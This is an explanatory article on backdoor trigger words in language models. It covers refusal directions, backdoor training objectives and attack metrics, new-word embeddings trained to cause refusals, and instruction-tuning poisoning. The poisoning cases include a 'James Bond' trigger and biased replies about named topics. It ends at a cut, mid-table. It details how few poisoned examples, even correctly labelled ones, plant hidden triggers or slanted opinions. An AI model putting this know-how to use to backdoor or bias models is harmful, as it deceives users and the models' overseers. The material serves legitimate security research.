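# Backdoor-style trigger words learned through fine-tuning, and how they change what a language model refuses

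## What a trigger word is, and how a language model comes to refuse

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train chat models, which answer users' questions, to decline some requests, such as those for help with a burglary. A trigger word is a word or phrase to which training has attached an effect it does not have in ordinary language. When it appears in a prompt, the model may answer a request it would otherwise decline, or decline one it would otherwise answer. On prompts without the trigger word, the model behaves much as before.

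A trigger word can be an ordinary word or a new string of letters. Someone needs only some influence over the model's training examples to attach the effect to it. Security researchers call the result a backdoor. Similar training can also have a milder effect, giving a word a good or bad association that affects how the model judges whatever the word describes.

### Tokens and embeddings

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. The most common way to build that vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, a compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to text. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into one new symbol. After enough merges, a frequent word is a single token, while a rare word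 stays in pieces. For example, *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) notes that "unhappiness" may be split into "un", "h" and "appiness". A made-up word is not frequent in any text, so it is nearly always split into several tokens, each of which occurs in other words the model was trained on.

For every token, the model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the token on input. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), each embedding has 4,096 entries. The embedding passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the combined information at that position. The numbers at a given position and layer are called the model's activations. After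 the last layer, the model turns the activations into a probability for every token that could come next.

The early layers also put split words back together. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, cut ordinary words in two and compared the results with those for the intact words. In Llama 2 7B, attention carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last, and the same layer's feed-forward network combines that signal with the last piece's own embedding. The result depends on where the word is cut. "Ad" plus "vanced" led to nearly the same predictions as the intact "advanced", but after "advance" plus "d" the model continued as if the "d" began a new word.

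A model does not combine the pieces of every word into a single representation, even when the word is real. Kaplan and colleagues took the activations at a word's last piece, fed them back to Llama 2 7B as a single token, and prompted the model to repeat the word. This worked from at least one layer for about 77% of multi-piece words and failed at every layer for the rest. They also shuffled the pieces of real words into nonwords, and a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart from the model's middle-layer activations with 89% accuracy. A made-up word is therefore not a neutral trigger, because it keeps the associations of its pieces and the model's activations distinguish it from familiar words. An experimenter who wants a more neutral trigger can add the word to the vocabulary as a new token with its own embedding.

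### How fine-tuning teaches refusal

After its long first training on general text, called pretraining, a model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, supplies that. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a reply $y$, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower a quantity called the loss:

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) = -\sum_{k}\log p_\theta(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k})$$

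The term inside the logarithm is the probability the model gives to the $k$-th token of the example reply, given the prompt and the reply so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes the model hardest to change where it gave the example reply a low probability.

A model learns to refuse in the same way. Developers mix harmful prompts, each paired with a polite refusal, into the ordinary examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing Bianchi and colleagues (2023), reports that a refusal share of around 5% is often enough for the model to reply safely to around 95% of harmful prompts. The procedure includes no rule about harm. The model learns whichever features of the prompts predict a refusal in the examples, and a single word can be such a feature.

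Developers also have other methods, such as preference training, where the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning and a preference method on three models of eight or nine billion parameters. They found that the method, and not just the data, changed how the model computes refusal. A finding about one model's refusals may therefore not apply to a model that was trained differently.

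Some developers have also moved away from flat refusals. OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse, but trained GPT-5 Thinking to aim for "safe completions", the most helpful replies that are still safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares the two. Experiments on trigger words mostly use small open models trained to refuse, and nearly all of these models' replies can be classed as "refused" or "answered".

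### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after the instruction, where the model is about to reply, and averaged each group. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction:

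$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each layer and position yields a candidate $r$, and the researchers kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal and the least effect on everything else. The projection $\hat r \cdot a$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one, measures how far a new prompt with activations $a$ lies towards the harmful group.

The direction distinguishes prompts and also affects whether a model refuses them. When Arditi's group added $r$ to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, a Google model, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the group suppressed the direction, the models refused harmful requests less often.

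Later work found more than a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. On Gemma 2 9B, the typical similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing the model's activations along any of them increased refusals in nearly the same way, on both harmful and harmless prompts, although the manner of refusing differed. The projection also fails to detect some refusals. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), it cleanly separated harmful requests that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered, but harmless requests that the model refused by mistake had projections similar to those of the answered ones. A low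 projection is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer, including when researchers use the projection to measure a trigger word's effect.

### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what the model learns. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern back to 2006, when Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning could be secure. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. The trigger is the word or phrase that activates the backdoor, and the payload is the behaviour that follows.

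Gu and colleagues brought backdoors to modern image classifiers, where the trigger can be a small patch in the picture and the payload a wrong label. In sentiment classifiers, which label reviews as positive or negative, the trigger can be a word. In the dissertation *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) trained versions of BERT, an early language model that reads text but does not chat, on four collections of reviews. The triggers were neutral words such as "entirely". At least 96% of triggered reviews got the wrong label, while accuracy on untriggered reviews stayed within 0.7 percentage points of clean models' accuracy.

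A backdoor in a classifier can only produce a wrong label, but a backdoor in a chat model can produce anything the model is able to write. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) lists altered sentiment, answers to forbidden prompts, refusals of legitimate ones, false content and nonsense. A refusal backdoor makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer when the trigger appears. The poisoned examples can enter during pretraining, fine-tuning or training on human feedback, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

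Bullwinkel and colleagues write a backdoored model as a conditional policy. With $T$ for the trigger, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the reply,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ is in } x \\ p^{\text{base}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model draws its reply from a target distribution when the prompt contains the trigger, and from a different distribution otherwise. In a refusal backdoor, the target distribution puts most of its probability on refusals, even when $x$ is a request for a cake recipe. The formula is an idealisation, because a real model has no line of code that checks for $T$, and it can also respond to text that is only close to $T$.

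The training loss shows how such a split comes about. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, write it as a clean term plus a triggered term:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(x, y;\theta) \;+\; \sum_{\text{triggered}} \ell(x \oplus T,\, y';\theta)$$

Here $x \oplus T$ is a prompt with the trigger inserted, and $y'$ is the changed reply. To lower the second term, the model must rely on some feature of the prompt that predicts $y'$. Topic, phrasing and length don't work, because clean examples share them but have normal replies, so relying on them lowers the second term but raises the first. If the trigger occurs almost only in the triggered examples, linking $T$ to $y'$ lowers the second term and barely raises the first. Makhlouf and colleagues describe this shortcut as the easiest solution, and one that ignores the rest of the prompt. A common word predicts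 $y'$ less well, because each clean example that contains it weakens the link. The first term also trains the model to keep its normal behaviour on clean prompts, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor entirely.

### Three measures

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test prompts on which the model behaves as it should. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of test prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the payload does not appear. Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it refuse requests containing the word "tarvel", and someone tests it using only harmless requests. The trigger and the counts are invented.

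| Harmless test prompts | Refused | Answered | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with "tarvel" | 184 | 16 | Attack success rate: 184/200 = 92% |
| 200 without it | 6 | 194 | Clean accuracy: 194/200 = 97% |
| 200 with "tarvil" | 30 | 170 | Near-trigger accuracy: 170/200 = 85% |

The model refuses 30 times with a word that resembles the trigger and 6 times with neither word, so the backdoor responds in part to a look-alike. Souly and colleagues point out that all three figures are scored from the attacker's point of view. High clean accuracy shouldn't reassure anyone, because it means that the backdoor is well hidden.

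An attack success rate also needs a baseline. Raghuram's group fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, to label film reviews, and put a three-word trigger phrase at the end of negative ones. The poisoned model called 99.23% of them positive. A model with the same fine-tuning but no poisoning called 9.87% of them positive by mistake, so the backdoor accounts for only the difference. The poisoned model's rate was 20.94% when one word of the phrase replaced all three.

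Recognising a refusal is a further problem. Arditi and colleagues searched replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which catches memorised refusals but doesn't show whether the rest of the reply makes sense or does harm. Souly's group had another language model, GPT-4o, sort the replies. Refusal rates from different papers may therefore differ a little because researchers counted refusals differently.

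### Connotation and switch

A word can acquire two things from training. One is a connotation, the favourable or unfavourable association it carries beyond what it denotes. If a model has learned to associate the invented brand name "Tarvel" with danger, it may rate a Tarvel kettle less favourably than another kettle, and perhaps refuse to explain how to descale it. This effect depends on the word's meaning, so it should be strong when the word describes the thing in question and weak when the word only appears elsewhere in the prompt, for example as the surname of the person asking.

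The other is a switch, which changes the reply regardless of what the word means or what the rest of the prompt is about. A model with a switch on "tarvel" would be as likely to refuse the surname case as the kettle case.

Some evidence suggests that a model could treat a trigger word either as a connotation or as a switch. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found one direction for how harmful a request is, read at the end of the user's instruction, and another for refusal itself. Steering Llama 3 along either direction made it refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% of cases for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. But in a prompting task designed to distinguish the two directions, steering along them had opposite effects. A connotation would presumably act on the model's assessment of the request and a switch on the refusal directly, though a user would see the same refusal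 either way.

The boundary between a trigger and a connotation may be less clear in practice. In the FLAN-T5 experiment, the poisoned examples all had correct labels, but the trigger phrase appeared only in positive reviews. Words pick up connotations in much the same way, from the contexts they appear in. Yet the phrase went on to override the content of nearly every negative review, as a switch would. Experiments can test how far triggers and connotations differ by training a new effect into a word, then varying what the word describes and where it appears.

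## A new word trained to mean refusal: the neologism experiments

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether an arbitrary token can come to control refusal. They gave a model a token that occurs in no text and trained only that token's embedding, leaving every existing parameter unchanged. When asked for an answer of the kind the new word names, the model declined ordinary questions that it would otherwise have answered. Associations from ordinary text cannot explain these refusals, because the token had none. Nor can a general change in the model's behaviour, because its existing parameters stayed the same.

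In the February 2025 position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed neologisms, or new words, as a way to understand and control models. They were not studying attacks. Their premise is that people and models divide up the world differently, so human words fit a model's concepts badly. They give the example of the 2016 Go match in which the program AlphaGo surprised top players with a move that may have been a response to a pattern they had no name for. A new word for such a pattern would be short enough to use, would combine with other words, and would discourage researchers from assuming that the model's concept matches a familiar human one.

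The same technique can teach a model a human concept. In the first trials, on Google's small Gemma 2B model, one new word helped the model write replies of a required length, which it never managed when asked in plain English. Another new word stood for "good", as defined by replies that Gemma had rated highly. When the researchers used this word to ask for a tiramisu recipe and an "extremely not" good response, the model declined, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. They had not trained the word to produce refusals, but Gemma often gave its own refusals the lowest ratings. This is only one example, but it shows a new word leading to a refusal through its learned meaning.

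### How the training works

The fuller study is *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first added a token, $c$, to the model's vocabulary and copied its embedding from an existing word unrelated to the target behaviour ("single", in the case of refusal). They then added a sentence containing $c$, such as "Give me a $c$ answer", to ordinary requests. They paired each request with two replies, a chosen one that shows the behaviour and a rejected one that is typical of the model's normal output.

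Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates how a small change to each number in the embedding would affect the loss, then moves the numbers in the direction that lowers it. The calculation runs back through every layer of the model, but only the embedding changes. In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained 4,096 numbers for each new word on Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The light form of fine-tuning they used for comparison trained about 3.4 million.

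Because the model is frozen, a prompt without the new word runs through exactly the original model, so clean accuracy cannot fall. For the same reason, the word can only bring out behaviour that the model could already produce. Gemma had learned to refuse before these experiments, and the training was a search for an input that would trigger a refusal.

Soft prompting, an older technique, also trains embeddings while the model stays frozen, but it places them in front of every input. Users can put a neologism in a sentence like any other word and choose when to include it.

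The distributional hypothesis from linguistics gives a reason to expect this to work. It holds that the contexts in which a word occurs define its meaning, and Hewitt and colleagues take it from J. R. Firth's writings of 1935 and 1957. A reader who meets an unknown word in enough sentences can usually work out what it means. For the new token $c$, the informative context is the reply that follows it, since no training example states that $c$ means refusal. A related method, *Concept Tokens* (2026), also freezes the model and trains one embedding, but it trains on written definitions that contain the new word.

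### The objective

Training looks for the embedding $E_c$ that gives the lowest average loss over all the requests and reply pairs:

$$\min_{E_c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request containing the new word, $y_c$ the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss uses the gain of each reply $y$, which is the rise in its log-probability since training began:

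$$g(y) = \log\frac{p_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The model with the current embedding gives $p_{\text{now}}$, and the model before training gives $p_{\text{start}}$. The loss for one pair has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_c)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $-\log\sigma(z)$ is large when $z$ is far below zero and approaches zero as $z$ grows. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls.

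The first term falls as the chosen reply gains on the rejected one, compared with where the two stood at the start. The second falls as the chosen reply itself becomes more probable than it was at the start. (Both DeepMind papers write the first term out in full, with a plus sign before the part that belongs to the starting model. Their verbal description calls for a minus sign, which Park and colleagues use and which gives the form shown here.)

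The second term penalizes the model for becoming less likely to write the chosen reply, which the first term alone can fail to do. Suppose that training lowers the log-probability of the chosen reply by 10 and that of the rejected reply by 30, with $\beta$ set to 1. The first term drops from 0.69 almost to zero because the chosen reply has become more likely relative to the rejected one. The second term rises from 0.69 to about 10, so the total loss goes up. In early experiments for the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues saw both probabilities fall, and the model's text degenerated. Adding the second term made training much more stable.

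### The refusal result

Hewitt and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open Google chat model with four billion parameters. They trained a separate word for each of seven simple behaviours, using 700 questions from a public collection called LIMA. They sampled each question three times, which made 2,100 training instances per word, and tested on 100 other LIMA questions. A stronger model wrote the chosen replies, which for the refusal word declined the question and gave an invented excuse.

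For flattery, refusal and wrong answers, another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated each reply from 1 to 10. Gemma's normal replies averaged 1.3 for refusal, and the chosen replies in the training data averaged 9.1. With the new word in the request, Gemma's replies averaged 8.7. The researchers express this as the share of the gap between normal behaviour and the training data that the word closes:

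$$\frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{normal score}}{\text{training-data score} - \text{normal score}} = \frac{8.7 - 1.3}{9.1 - 1.3} = \frac{7.4}{7.8} \approx 95\%$$

This compares average ratings and does not count refusals, so it is not an attack success rate. An average of 8.7 could come from nearly all flat refusals and a few full answers, or from most replies being evasive to a similar degree. Either way, the shift is large for a change to one embedding.

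The other behaviours were mostly as easy to attach to a word:

| Behaviour | Measure | Normal | Training data | With the new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | Words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 36% |
| Short text | Words | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 105% |
| Single sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | Share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
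| Flattery | Rating, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | Rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answers | Rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

A figure above 100% means the word's effect went beyond the training examples. For instance, the word for short text produced replies averaging 54 words after training on replies of 90 words.

The exception is the word for long text, which lengthened replies by about a third when the training data called for nearly double. A full paragraph of English demanding exhaustive detail closed only 39% of the gap, so the limit may be how much this small model can write rather than how much a single embedding can express.

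The choice of loss mattered too. With the plain likelihood loss used in ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't use rejected replies, the refusal word closed 79% of the gap instead of 95%, and the word for using "like" closed 30% instead of 103%.

A model can also learn a new word without any training. Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of each behaviour into the prompt and asked the model to learn the word from them. Gemma closed 67% of the refusal gap this way, much less than it did with the trained embedding. Two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed 110% and 109%. So training the embedding may only have an advantage in small models, at least for a concept as simple as refusal.

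A trained word is also not necessarily stronger than plain English. Park and colleagues trained one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The short-answer word closed 95.5% of its gap, compared with 94.8% for ordinary written instructions. The word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for instructions. They did not train a word for refusal, but a user who wants a refusal can already ask for one in English. The DeepMind result is interesting because a token with no history acquired nearly the full effect from examples alone.

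### Asking the model what the word means

The model can often describe the new word, even though its training never included a description. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization. They asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, or for a description of the answers it stood for, and supplied the first few words of the reply so that the model would answer directly.

Such a description could easily be invented, so the researchers check it with a method they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word with the synonym or description and measure whether the same behaviour follows. If "Give me a nonfunctional answer" makes the model refuse, "nonfunctional" captures some of what the refusal word does.

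It did so in part. The most common synonym for the refusal word, "ineffective", raised the average refusal rating from 1.3 to 3.1, closing 23% of the gap. The most effective, "nonfunctional", raised it to 4.7, closing 44%. Other suggestions had almost no effect, with "unit" and "segment" each scoring 1.4. "Give me a segment answer" is just as odd a request as the ones that worked, so the strangeness of the phrase alone does not produce refusals.

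Longer descriptions worked better. The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, and a very similar set without the word. Gemini 2.5 Flash then condensed both sets of answers into one instruction. For refusal, this instruction brought the rating to 7.2 and closed 76% of the gap.

However, the instruction does not mention declining a request. It asks for a rigid, detached manner and for vague, incomplete or evasive replies, sometimes with stray symbols. Perhaps Gemma's answers described something close to refusal without calling it that. Or the judge may have given high refusal ratings to replies that were merely useless. The average rating is consistent with either explanation. Gemini's part in writing the instruction also complicates the interpretation. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for the "like" word, Gemini copied the habit visible in Gemma's answers rather than anything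 Gemma had said about the word.

Some of the synonyms seem to reflect the embedding's starting point. The "like" word began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. The word for short text began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. An embedding can apparently take on a new effect while keeping much of its old meaning, which a question about synonyms may bring out. The refusal word also began as "single", which might explain "unit" and "segment".

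A model's account of a new word is therefore a hypothesis to test. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's blog post on the work, acknowledges that it is still unknown under what conditions models can give such accounts. Whether a model can report a trigger that fine-tuning has hidden in its weights is a separate question.

### The case of "lack"

The idea of plugging a synonym back in came from an early, informal experiment in which Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma's reply falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "no", "absence" and "lack" among the synonyms. According to the blog post, the team had hoped for something like "short" or "concise" and at first took "lack" for a negative result.

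When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The phrase also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never received the new embedding. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated to another but that has a similar effect on models.

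It is debatable how far "lack" deserves that name. Hewitt and colleagues note that it shares no word pieces with any synonym for brevity they know of, such as "laconic", so the effect does not come from overlapping tokens. Nor does an odd noun always shorten replies. "Give me a record answer" left Gemma at 42.8 sentences, though "text" reduced this to 17.7. But an English speaker asked for a "lack answer" might well guess that it should be scanty. The two models also come from the same company and may have learned from similar data, so the transfer between them is weaker evidence than it first appears that models in general share this meaning.

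The ordinary words "lack" and "nonfunctional" changed the behaviour of an unmodified model when placed in the right sentence, even though no one had trained them as triggers. The baseline for an ordinary trigger word therefore has to include the word's effect before training.

### A word that asks for its effect

The refusal word behaves partly like an ordinary word and partly like a switch. Most of the training used a single request frame, "Give me a $c$ answer", and the effect depended partly on that frame. Averaged over five behaviours including refusal, words trained on this frame closed 101% of the gap when tested on it and 75% when the researchers worded the request differently. Training on a range of wordings raised the second figure to 96%, but those models also trained for about ten times as many steps, which may explain part of the improvement.

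Negation gives better evidence that the model treats the token as a word. The single-frame words had never appeared with "not" in training. When the researchers asked for a "not $c$" answer, the behaviour still appeared, but at only about 24% of the gap on average. If the token were purely a switch, adding "not" would have made no difference. Similarly, in an example from Park and colleagues, putting "not" before their word for child-friendly answers made the reply more technical, and "anti-" made it more technical still.

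Combining words was less reliable. In the DeepMind experiments, requests for two behaviours at once averaged 52% with single-frame training. In Park's experiments, adding the word for short answers cut the child-friendly word's effect from 69.2% to 23.4% of the gap.

The trained embeddings also had unusually large norms (an embedding's norm is its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Hewitt and colleagues worried that this might disturb the model's processing more generally, so they tried adding a penalty to the loss whenever the norm exceeded 1. When trained on several wordings, the refusal word closed 108% of the gap with or without the penalty, so the effect on refusal does not seem to need an oversized embedding.

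The larger difference from a backdoor is that the user requested the refusal. Every test request in these experiments openly asked for a certain kind of answer. None used the new word as a person's name, for example, or mentioned it in passing in a question about something else. The experiments therefore don't show whether the word would make the model refuse someone who wanted an answer, as the trigger of a refusal backdoor does.

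Unlike data poisoning, adding a neologism requires access to edit the model's vocabulary and embeddings. The new word then works only in that copy of the model.

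## Words that acquire a good or bad connotation from instruction data

Someone can change how a model treats a word by contributing training examples, without access to the model itself. Outsiders can do this because developers take some of their fine-tuning data from public collections and user submissions. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that about a hundred poisoned examples could give a phrase a favourable association, which the model also applied in tasks that had no poisoned examples.

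### A phrase that turns criticism into praise

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, trained versions of Tk-Instruct with between 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Tk-Instruct is a family of open models that follow written instructions for tasks such as labelling or summarising a text. The researchers used ten collections of labelled text, half about sentiment and half about toxicity (whether a comment is abusive), and put poisoned examples into five of them. The trigger phrase was "James Bond", but an attacker could choose any other phrase.

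The researchers then tested the model on thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. Four involved classifying the sentiment of reviews and tweets, and nine involved detecting hate speech, threats, insults and similar content in comments. The researchers took texts whose correct label was unfavourable, replaced names in them with "James Bond", and counted how often the model gave the favourable label instead.

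With 100 poisoned examples, the three-billion-parameter model got 92.8% of these texts wrong. With more poisoned examples, the error rate came close to 100% for both this model and the 11-billion-parameter one, and accuracy on ordinary text did not drop. The 92.8% figure is not very precise, since another comparison with 100 poisoned examples found rates around 70%, and the researchers note that results varied between training runs.

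In their abstract, Wan and colleagues describe phrases acquiring a negative polarity, but nearly all their experiments made the phrase favourable. They tried to make a phrase unfavourable only once, with "James Bond", and the error rate was 81%. They also succeeded in making the insult "this talentless actor" favourable.

The favourable answer is "positive" in one task and "no threat" in another, so the model must have linked the phrase to something more general than a single memorised label. The link is close to a connotation, in that the phrase is tied to the good side of whatever question the model is given.

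A much simpler model shows how so few examples can be enough. Wan's group reasoned from a classifier that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up:

$$p(\text{positive} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs in the text, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\sigma$ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In this classifier, a word's connotation is just its weight. Suppose the words of an angry review add up to −3, which gives a probability of about 0.05. If training has given "James Bond" a weight of 6, adding the name once raises the total to 3 and the probability to about 0.95, even though the angry words are still there.

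When an example labelled "positive" contains the phrase once, a training step raises the phrase's weight in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier already gives that label. Praise that scores 0.95 hardly moves the weight, while an angry text falsely labelled "positive", which might score 0.05, moves it about nineteen times as far. Results for Tk-Instruct were consistent with this. With 100 examples, the error rate was 92.8% when false labels were allowed and 55.6% when all the labels were correct. With 400 correctly labelled examples, it was 77.6%. Correct labels are still the more worrying case, because a person checking the data would find nothing wrong with them.

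The false association also took longer to learn than the tasks. After two of the ten passes through the data, the three-billion-parameter model made the error on only 21.4% of the texts, while its ordinary accuracy was already within 4.5% of its final value.

It is less clear that the model had learned a good connotation for "James Bond". In the researchers' example, a poisoned model answers "No Threat" to a sentence that wishes violence on people who like James Bond films. A reader who admired James Bond would still see the threat. The phrase changed the label of the whole text regardless of how the text related to it, and in this respect it behaved like a switch across one family of tasks.

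### The smallest worked example

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, built models small enough to examine in detail, each with 338,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 250 words per sentiment. The training texts have no grammar. Positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones, so the model only has to learn to continue the sentiment. In 3% of the texts, the researchers switched the sentiment from positive to negative after the word "love".

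To test the model, they gave it two words and looked at the ten words it ranked as most likely to come next.

| Two-word input | Share of the ten candidates that are negative |
|---|---|
| Positive, positive | 0.01 |
| Positive, "love" | 0.35 |
| Positive, negative | 1.00 |
| Negative, positive | 0.04 |

An ordinary negative word flips the mood completely, but "love" makes only about a third of the candidates negative. In a second version of the model, which also had neutral words, the share of negative candidates after a positive word and "love" was 0.23. The effect is probably partial because "love" also occurs in ordinary positive texts.

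The second version represented "love" differently from ordinary negative words. After its first layer, the activations for positive, negative and neutral pairs formed separate clusters, and pairs ending in "love" formed a cluster of their own. Lamparth and Reuel then replaced the first layer's feed-forward network with a simple matrix and adjusted it. They found a setting at which the model predicted negative words after "love" (0.41) but hardly any after two ordinary negative words (0.08). Because the adjustment changed the model, this doesn't prove that the two effects were separate beforehand, but it does show that a word can lead the model to predict negative words without sharing whatever gives ordinary negative words that effect.

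### From labels to opinions

Two months after the Berkeley paper, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, found a similar effect in free-form replies, which are less restricted than labels. They used the seven-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, an early open chat model trained on 52,000 instructions. For each of three topics, they replaced 1% of the training data with questions about the topic and subtly negative replies about it. They also trained a control model on the same kind of questions with ordinary replies. The table shows the share of negative replies to 200 new questions about each topic.

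| Topic | Original Alpaca | With ordinary replies added | With negative replies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, then US president | 0.0% | 0.5% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 4.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The middle column shows that extra training on a topic doesn't by itself make the model negative about it. With only 52 examples, 0.1% of the data, the share of negative replies about Biden was still 40%. Beyond 1% the effect stopped growing, probably because some test questions ask for plain facts or a person's achievements, and a negative reply would answer them badly.

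Yan and colleagues suggest that the amount of earlier text about a topic explains the differences. Alpaca's base model had learned from decades of argument about abortion, whereas OpenAI was fairly new, so fine-tuning had less to override. This is only a guess, because it rests on three topics. If it is right, an invented word should be the easiest to give a connotation, since there is no earlier text about it.

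This looks more like a connotation than the James Bond result does. The poisoned model's opinions changed when it discussed the topic, and its replies about comparable topics barely changed. But all the test questions were about the topic. The researchers did not try a question that mentions Biden in passing, where a connotation and a switch would have different effects. *ToxScreen* (2026), a later study of how to detect poisoned models, leaves the same gap. It trained in a negative view of one named person and counted a success only when the reply discussed that person. This sensibly excludes replies that are negative about everything, but it would also miss a name that made replies about something else more negative.

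It is unclear whether larger models pick up connotations more easily. In Wan's experiments, the three-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million one. Its error rate was already near 100%, so the 11-billion model could not do much worse. The same group also trained models so that "James Bond" derailed any task, and their answers averaged two characters. In that test the smallest model was affected more than the largest, with scores falling by 36.9 points and 25.0 points respectively. Yan's group found little difference between models with seven and 13 billion parameters.

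In the broadest comparison, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several families of models on data that included politically biased news. Larger models learned the bias more readily on average, although the trend was statistically significant only in the last two of five passes through the data. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the trend was clearly reversed. Bowen and colleagues point out that the smallest Gemma 2 model, with two billion parameters, was unusually easy to poison, so the reversal may come from that model's vulnerability rather than from the larger models' resistance to poisoning.

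### Position, wording and subject matter

A small FLAN-T5 model learned to treat "tell me seriously" as a sign of a positive review, but the effect depended heavily on where the phrase appeared. If the phrase had acquired a connotation, it should have had much the same effect anywhere in a text. Raghuram and colleagues trained the model with the phrase at the end of film reviews, then tested it with the phrase in other positions and with other kinds of review. They measured the share of negative reviews that the model called positive.

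| Test reviews | Phrase at the end | Phrase at the start | Phrase at a random place | Unpoisoned model, phrase at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, same collection as in training | 99.23% | 67.87% | 35.20% | 9.87% |
| Films, another collection | 72.94% | 25.74% | 14.10% | 6.67% |
| Services | 84.97% | 23.13% | 11.10% | 2.97% |
| Products | 77.47% | 37.17% | 10.87% | 3.70% |

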